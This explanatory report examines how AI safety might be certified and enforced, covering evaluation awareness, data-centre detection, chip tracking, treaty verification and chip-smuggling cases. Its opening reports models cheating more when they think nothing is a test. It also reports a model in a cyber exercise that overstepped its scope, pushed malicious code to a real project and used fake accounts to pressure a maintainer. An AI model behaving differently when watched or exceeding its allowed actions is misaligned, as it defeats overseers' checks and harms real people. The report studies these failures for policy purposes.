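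Some evidence suggests that recent models behave differently when they think they may be being tested. For the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice began the instructions by telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the pattern held more widely, a certifier could find a fault only about a fifth as often as it occurs in real use.

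Anthropic's own audits support this. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, the company found that in 43% of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

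A model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse rather than better, so the direction of the effect is not obvious. In July 2026 AISI set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code.

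Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the exercise for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested.

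Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to treat the situation as simulated. A failed test therefore gives a certifier good reason to refuse a certificate, but a pass is a much weaker reason to grant one.

Telling a safe AI system from an unsafe one is likely to get harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

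### Certifying the version and the evidence

Lawmakers could reply that regulators in other fields also approve products without a perfect test. An aviation authority approves an aircraft design based on engineering analysis and test flights, then requires every aircraft of that type to match it. A drug regulator approves a medicine for stated uses based on evidence from trials, and can withdraw it if it harms patients. An AI certificate could likewise record that the developer followed a required process, that outsiders examined the evidence, and that the approval covers one version for certain uses.

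A safety certificate would have to name the exact version of a system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model sold in two forms. Fable is for general use, while Mythos is for vetted customers and has looser safeguards in fields such as biology. A certificate that named only the underlying model would cover both. Test results can also describe an earlier version of a system. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, published its findings on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2 in November, but they describe an early snapshot that it had examined by 23 September.

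Developers already produce something like the evidence such a law might require. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case on misalignment into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. An outside examiner could challenge each claim separately. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. New evidence can also change the assessment, as it can for a drug. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after its models broke into real systems during tests.

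This approach is workable and is probably the only kind of certification a government could introduce soon. But unlike an aircraft wing, a model can't be assumed to behave the same way in a test as in ordinary use. The law would enforce the use of *certified* AI, and some certified systems might turn out to be misaligned. Inspectors could at least use the identification methods above to check compliance.

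### What an alarm is worth

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if few systems are unsafe. Imagine 10,000 deployed systems, of which 2%, or 200, are unsafe. The test catches 95% of unsafe systems and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It finds 190 of the 200 but also flags 490 of the 9,800 safe ones:

share of alarms that are right = 190 ÷ (190 + 490) = 28%

The table changes the test or the share of unsafe systems. Two rows use the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured.

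| Case | Unsafe systems caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Test catches every unsafe system | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 20% of systems are unsafe | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| Fingerprinting | 190 | 294 | 39% |
| Statistical comparison of replies | 163 | 458 | 26% |
| Second, independent test of every flagged system | 181 | 25 | 88% |

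An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation rather than an automatic fine. If every alarm brought a fine of £100,000, innocent firms would pay £49 million in total and guilty ones £19 million. Honest firms would soon demand the law's repeal.

A second test helps greatly, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a company's instructions caused a false alarm in the test of Miao and colleagues, repeating that test would probably cause another. It would be better to follow a remote test with a different kind of check, such as examining the company's settings and the hash of its weights. With two tests, however, more unsafe systems go undetected, about 20 instead of 10 in this example.

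Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million records of model activity in two stages, after discovering that its models had entered real systems during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%, that showed simple signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. But Anthropic had every record on its own machines, whereas a government inspector would have to get them from the companies under suspicion.

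Inspectors can also get more from each test by starting where unsafe systems are more common, such as among customers of very cheap resellers. If 20% of the systems they tested were unsafe, five out of every six systems they flagged would actually be unsafe.

Deterrence may require only a modest number of inspections. In the earlier example, the freight company would obey the law once its chance of being caught exceeded 2.9% a month. With a test that catches 95% of unsafe systems, inspectors would have to check each company about once every 33 months. For 10,000 companies, they would make roughly 305 checks a month and get about six correct alarms and 15 false ones. The calculation assumes that follow-up confirms every correct alarm and leads to a penalty, and that the company shows the inspector the system it really uses.

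## Can AI be monitored worldwide as the atmosphere is?

No signal from AI has all the properties that let scientists catch the secret producers of CFC-11. Foam makers could not stop the gas from escaping, and it spread worldwide and lasted for decades. Instruments could tell it apart from every other gas, and the stations that traced it to China were outside the country, so scientists did not need the Chinese government's permission to measure it.

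The table sets the main candidates for AI against these properties.

| Signal | Can an evader avoid leaving it? | Does it spread or last? | Does it identify the model? | Must the observed country agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centres | Hardly at the largest sites, easily at small ones | Buildings last, but analysts have to look in the right place | No | No |
| Electricity use | Same as above | Only in the utility's records | No | Usually |
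| Chip production and sales records | With difficulty for AI chips, easily for ordinary computers | Records last, but chips can move | No | No, if chip makers elsewhere cooperate |
| Internet scans for model servers | Yes, by closing the server to outsiders | No | Often, if the server reports the name honestly | No |
| Download counts | Yes, by copying the file from somebody else | Only in the host's records | Yes, at the moment of download | No, if the host cooperates |
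| Incident and attack reports | Yes, if nobody notices the harm | Sometimes | Rarely | Victims have to report |

### Data centres from above

Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds large AI data centres through news, building permits and satellite images. Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Analysts count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that roughly how much power the chips use. At a Google site in Omaha, they calculated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling from seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly what a permit stated. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time.

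On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The method also works in countries that might not admit inspectors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing others.

Some sites are harder to assess. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook one kind of cooling for another and first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Even a perfect estimate would not show which company was renting the machines or which models it ran.

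The method also depends on the data centre's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what can be detected from outside data centres as they get smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on a building this small (about 2,000 square metres) |
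| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

The smallest of these fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The evidence that satellite images can identify data centres above 10 MW comes from one study, in which a computer program recognised every one above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better.

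Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A site using 0.1 MW is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. The records also belong to utilities, so a foreign government would normally need the host country's help to see them.

A government could also hide larger data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could technically put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but only under demanding conditions. Investigators would be most likely to notice such a site during construction, because few companies make the pressure vessels, and ships that lay power cables broadcast their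 positions. A data centre in a disused mine would be much easier to maintain than one on the seabed.

### A training run and a single server

How large a site a developer needs depends on how much calculation the training takes. Epoch AI puts the H100's peak speed at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips average a third of that, 100 of them would take about 175 days to perform 10²⁴ operations:

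10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 6.6 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 175 days

Each tenfold increase in the size of the run takes ten times as many chips to finish in the same time.

| Training run (operations) | H100-equivalents to finish in 175 days | Would satellite images reveal the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 100 | No |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | Usually |
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | Almost certainly, unless somebody went to great lengths to hide it |

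Proposed treaties set very different limits on the computation used to train an AI system. Two of those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit them above 10²⁴, and satellites would be almost useless for enforcing that limit. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, so a government would have to lower its limit over time to keep covering the same dangers.

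Running a finished model takes much less hardware. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

People often compress models to 4 bits per parameter. A model with 14 billion parameters then needs 7 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a gaming graphics card. One with a trillion parameters, like some of the largest open-weight models, needs 500 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes, can store that model and have some memory left to run it. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, the server would draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. A site would need 1,250 such servers before satellite images could reliably reveal it.

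One server would be ample for the freight company in the earlier examples, since its 20,000 requests a month come to about one every two minutes. Many businesses could make do with a smaller model, such as one from the Qwen3.5 family (February 2026), which Gomes cites.

### Following the chips

Officials could instead start monitoring at the chip factory. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. This supply chain is even narrower than the one the Montreal Protocol's negotiators faced. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is technically feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site.

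Existing chips are harder to account for. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to unspecified Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these but would still leave about a million untraced. If those were all as powerful as an H100, they would fill 125,000 of the servers described above.

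Ownership of the world's AI computing capacity is at least concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could therefore learn a lot from five companies, but it would have to ask them about their customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign that power to the cloud companies and do not record which country the chips are in. Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of use in September 2026, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but these cover only five leading developers.

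Chip records would not help with a model running on a gaming computer. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, as do most proposals that rely on counting chips.

### Scanning for open model servers

Only internet scans have found small machines in large numbers. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, which maps devices connected to the internet, looked for computers running Ollama, free software for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Anybody can then query the computer for a list of its models and what they can do.

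The scanners recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines in 130 countries over 293 days, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026). About 23,000 machines (13%) accounted for nearly 76% of the observations, while 36% appeared only once. If the scanners counted internet addresses, some machines that appeared once may be home computers already counted under another address. The number of machines in use at any one time was therefore much lower than 175,108.

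The results show what kind of AI people run outside the big companies' services:

- The most common models came from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families.
- Most were small. Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the largest group, on 26% of machines, and 72% of the compressed formats recorded used 4 bits.
- More than 48% of machines advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or operate other software.
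- At least 201 machines used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

The last figure, about 0.1% of the total, is a minimum because the scanners could read only the instructions that a server revealed. They could not have detected a model whose owner had fine-tuned it to stop refusing requests but kept its original name.

Scanning needs nobody's permission, and it often reveals the name of the model, which satellite images cannot. But it counts only people who left their models reachable from the internet. Some did so by accident, and most were probably breaking no law. If a mandate made their models illegal, they could change the setting back in a minute and keep using them, and the count would fall even if nobody stopped using an unsafe model.

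Finding a machine is also easier than finding its owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16–19% of the machines, depending on the method. Large cloud companies hosted 32% and could switch off a customer who broke the law. Another 32% were on telecom and home networks, where security teams often cannot do this.

### Downloads and attacks

A model host such as Hugging Face records which file is downloaded and when, so download counts are better than scans at identifying a model, but worse at measuring its use. One person might download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines, while a company's automated tests might download it a thousand times and hardly use it. Once a mandate began, law-abiding hosts would remove uncertified models, so their records of those models would end as the illegal trade started. Meta had no such records when LLaMA's leaked weights spread by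 torrent.

Hosts' public pages also do little to help trace a model's origin. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models.

Reports of attacks and accidents measure harm, which matters more than the number of copies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noticed the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 without access to the attackers' machines. But no one can tell from that rise how much open models and illegal resellers each contributed. Relying on such reports is a little like looking for secret CFC-11 plants by counting skin cancers, because the damage appears late, has other causes, and is hard to trace to those responsible. Misalignment would be even harder to detect this way, since a model that quietly falsified a freight company's accounts might never be reported.

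### Proposals for checking an AI treaty

Governments may refuse to restrain their own AI developers unless they can check on those in other countries, and researchers have proposed many ways to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by what they require: little or no access to the suspected country, that country's consent, or special rules about hardware.

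Monitoring methods that need no consent have a long history. The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections during the Cold War, so the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on "national technical means": satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and espionage (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). Missile silos are easy to recognise in photographs, but for AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as only a supplement, because a determined government could get around them. It proposes six main methods, or layers, and judges them in words rather than percentages.

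| Layer | What it does | Judgement of Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Clearest view of the work, but severe unsolved security problems |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips, but the strongest kind needs redesigned equipment |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare a site's activity with its declared work | Can be added to existing chips, but imprecise |
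| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready soonest, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple and familiar, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected violators | May work without consent, effectiveness unclear |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but that people could probably circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Security flaws in existing chips support their caution. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 newly discovered vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in chips already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

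Relying on people to report violations works better for large projects than small ones. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be about 94%. For a contractor and two managers at a freight company, it would be about 3%.

All six layers were designed for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Baker and colleagues say that chip features and network taps might also help monitor small-scale use, but that methods based on staff and sensors probably would not. The proposals therefore fit a treaty on training large models much better than a mandate that covers every business.

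Inspectors could start before the more advanced technology was ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's gates and perimeter as highly feasible and achievable with less than two years' preparation. Under the draft treaty, governments would accept continuous checks at declared sites. Where the work was sensitive, the checks would be more automated and foreign inspectors would have less access. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors could not tell what a monitored site was doing, they could have its power cut off as a last resort.

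Inspectors also need access to undeclared sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another member, which may not refuse. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice. But governments can stop cooperating. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia halted American inspections of its nuclear forces in August 2022 and suspended its part in the New START treaty in February 2023.

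### Secrecy, privacy and state power

Monitoring data centres could expose trade secrets, which sampling the air does not. The United States once rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose companies' confidential information. AI companies have similar worries about their weights, training methods and customers' data. A network tap could also be used for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design for these devices, take random ones apart to check them, and limit what they can transmit.

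Some proposals would give governments new powers over computers. An AI chip could be built to work only if it regularly received permission, which would make a hidden data centre useless. But whoever issued the permissions could also shut down a rival's hospitals or an opponent's business. Requiring several parties to approve each shutdown would reduce the danger, although they might fail to agree in a real emergency. Baker and colleagues also decline to recommend research on better lie detectors, which would make interviews more reliable, because governments could abuse them.

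For the small systems that a mandate would have to cover, the problem is mainly privacy. A company with a large data centre expects to deal with regulators, but checking who runs a model on a home computer would require monitoring software on private machines or searches of people's homes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses international search warrants for properties, files and computers, possibly approved by an international judge whom the host country had accepted. This could work for a few suspected laboratories, but no court could examine each of the 175,108 machines in the SentinelLABS scan.

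### What total would reveal evasion?

The CFC-11 case began with an anomaly in the world total, followed by a search for the source. Similarly, an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002 before international inspectors went in and found violations.

For hidden data centres, the obvious total is the number of AI chips:

missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips at declared sites

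Suppose manufacturers have made 20 million chips, owners have declared 18 million, and analysts believe that one million have been scrapped. That leaves one million missing, or only half a million if 1.5 million were actually scrapped. Because the estimate depends on how long chips last, investigators would learn more from a change in the number missing than from the number itself, as with CFC-11. If it jumped by 300,000 in a year and analysts had not changed how they calculated it, investigators could go through sales records and satellite images and ask to inspect the most likely sites.

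This would reveal hidden chips, but not an unsafe model running on a declared chip. To detect one, a regulator would have to compare the work a data centre could do with the work its certified systems reported. Small gaps would be impossible to interpret. In a centre with 10,000 chips, a 5% sensor error would equal the work of 500 chips, enough to run about 60 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

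Neither sum covers a server in a back office. For such servers, the closest substitute for an air sample may be a random sample of businesses, modeled roughly on Hessen's survey of car repair shops. If inspectors visited 1,000 randomly chosen firms and confirmed uncertified systems at 50, the share of firms breaking the law would be about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Repeating the survey every year would show whether evasion was rising and in which industries, so inspectors could concentrate on those.

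The survey would give a minimum estimate of how many firms have illegal systems, because some would hide them before the visit. It would not cover private individuals or criminals, or measure how much each firm used its illegal systems. It would need legal authority in each country, so a government that preferred not to know its evasion rate could decline to measure it.

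## What has enforcement against AI chips and unsafe AI products achieved?

Governments have enforced rules on AI chips, models and apps, but have never had to enforce a broader mandate to use aligned AI. The chip rules have the fullest enforcement record, partly because customs officers can seize a chip as they can a cylinder of refrigerant. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rule in October 2023 and extended it in April 2025 to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

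### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling. It combines two methods and puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One starts from court cases and news reports about chips that left the lawful supply chain. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed:

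total smuggled = known chips that arrived ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Suppose 130,000 of the known H100-equivalents really arrived.

| Share that comes to light | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 80% | 162,500 |

Epoch AI's central assumption is that the authorities detect 25% of chip smuggling. Nobody has measured this share, so it took guidance from the detection rates for tax evasion, about 25%, and corporate fraud, about 33%.

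The list of known cases also depends heavily on two companies, which together account for 89% of its total. Servers made by Supermicro, an American manufacturer, account for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and chips missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for another 111,000. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is possible that none of the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for this.

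The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Sellers are fairly easy to find because Chinese law does not forbid the trade. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The resulting total ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million, so choosing a central estimate takes a good deal of judgement. The method's central estimate up to the end of 2025 is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the court cases and news reports.

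The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) puts these chips at about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is close, at 169,000 chips, but Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same was true of some of the CFC estimates.

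Epoch AI's figures imply that smuggled chips were roughly 35% of China's supply, with a range of 19% to 57%. This calculation uses a lawful supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI equates 300,000 to a quarter of the computing power that China imported lawfully or made itself. Only the low end of the range is close to the evasion rate of 17–23% that campaigners' figures imply for HFCs in the European Union. However, smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's AI chips.

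Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence of chip diversion, arguing that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told lawmakers that diversion was "a fact", Quartz reported, and the guilty pleas since then support his claim.

### Shell companies and dummy servers

American prosecutors have charged eleven people in four main cases since November 2025, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026).

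| Case | Scale | Route | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 older A100 chips exported, $3.89 million received from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges announced in November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Warehouses in the United States | Owner and company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it sent to China within weeks | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one defendant denies the charges |
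| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Owner arrested in October 2026 |

The methods resemble those of the CFC smugglers. The US Department of Justice alleges that Janford Realtor, despite its name, was a front for buying and exporting chips. The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the Texas case, in which prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

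According to The Wire China, Hao Global bought its chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Customs officers watching Malaysia and Singapore would have missed these purchases because the buyer was an American company.

The Supermicro case shows how smugglers can defeat an inspection. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. When Supermicro's compliance staff inspected in August 2025, the defendants had filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas, which an inspector would have detected by switching on a few machines. Before a later visit by the Commerce Department, security cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer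 to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas.

One of the two men, a broker called Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). In the newest case, which is also still unproven, an FBI official alleges that the defendant sold the technology to the Chinese government itself (US Department of Justice, 2026, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*).

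Trade records reveal much less than these investigations, because they can only show chips that somebody described fairly honestly on the paperwork. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 3% of the value of what prosecutors say was shipped in a few weeks in the Supermicro case.

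### Fines, seizures and prices

Officials have seized only a small part of the trade. In the Texas investigation, they took more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 466,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, which would be worth about $14 billion at $30,000 each. The Texas seizure equals about 0.4% of that. There were other seizures, but European authorities may have caught 6% of smuggled HFCs in 2020, and to match even that share, officials would have needed to seize about $840 million.

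Investigators have been better at detecting illegal shipments afterwards than at intercepting them. A single arrest can expose years of earlier shipments, as the false export papers did in Miami. This is one reason Epoch AI assumes a much higher rate of detection than of interception.

Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for smuggling semiconductor technology to China in the year to May 2026. But about $347 million of this came from two established companies, Applied Materials and Cadence Design Systems, which sell chip-making equipment and design software. Applied Materials paid twice the value of what it had shipped, a penalty that a shell company with no money could not pay.

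Prices suggest that smuggling became harder in 2026. Nvidia's B300 server cost about 4 million yuan ($565,000) on the Chinese black market at the end of 2025. By June the price had more than doubled, traders told the Financial Times (reported by the Taiwanese site TechNews). By late November the highest price was $3.4 million (Ferreira 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*), five to six times what an American buyer pays.

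*China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links the earlier part of the price rise to arrests and a customs freeze, although strong demand alone could have raised prices. It also reports that buyers were settling for worse hardware. Five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000, and some buyers adapted gaming cards.

Higher prices also give smugglers more reason to try. Suppose a smuggler buys a server for $600,000, spends $60,000 on transport and bribes, and would pay a $600,000 penalty if caught. The break-even formula used for CFCs gives these results:

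| Black-market price | Penalty | Chance of capture at which smuggling stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | $600,000 | 30% |
| $3.4 million | $600,000 | 69% |
| $3.4 million | $1.2 million | 60% |

At November's highest price, even a fine of twice the server's value would deter a smuggler only if officials caught well over half of the shipments. The risk of prison may deter smugglers more than fines do. The main charge in the Supermicro case carries up to 20 years in prison, while the longest sentence in the first years of the CFC campaign was 57 months.

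CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, had about $55 million a year for enforcement. CNAS recommended a larger enforcement budget and rewards for whistleblowers.

### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China by renting it over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. Until recently, American rules generally allowed this. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling exclude such rentals.

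On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict remote access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical exports. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

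The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 standard servers, each of which could run a model with a trillion parameters. A Chinese company could still run very large models for many customers without anyone needing a licence, but it would be short of chips for a leading training run. 758 H100s would take 175 days to do about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations at the training speeds assumed earlier.

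Companies might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places. The rule adds together data centres that share work as a single system, but not separate ones. It also depends on what the supplier knows about its customers' owners, and a company willing to use a shell company to buy chips could also use one to rent them. An inspector would need the data centre's customer records, because renting chips doesn't move any cargo across a border.

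The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The first three appear in the prosecutions as transit countries. Many buyers with American headquarters are exempt, though sellers must report those deals. Smugglers have already used American companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some Chinese-owned firms in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips on to Southeast Asia.

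It is too early to measure compliance because data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule that set this deadline also abolished an American control on exporting certain model weights. The government had introduced that control in January 2025 and stopped enforcing it that May.

The United States now also allows licensed sales to China of H200-class chips, the kind that Hao Global smuggled, under conditions set by a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register. A company may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped for use in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users. Lawful H200s could draw customers away from smugglers, as recycled CFC-12 and cheaper conversions once did, but they do not meet the demand for the more powerful B300.

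### Chips that prove where they are

CNAS proposes software that would let a chip's owner prove that it is not in China. One way to do this is to time a message. A trusted server in, say, Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

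If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur. The nearest part of China is more than 1,800 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be in China. A slow reply would not prove that the chip is in China, because the network might be busy.

Regular checks of this kind would have exposed the replica servers in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server cannot sign a message. CNAS suggests that BIS could require such checks as a condition of export licences. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require tracking technology to be built into the chips, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

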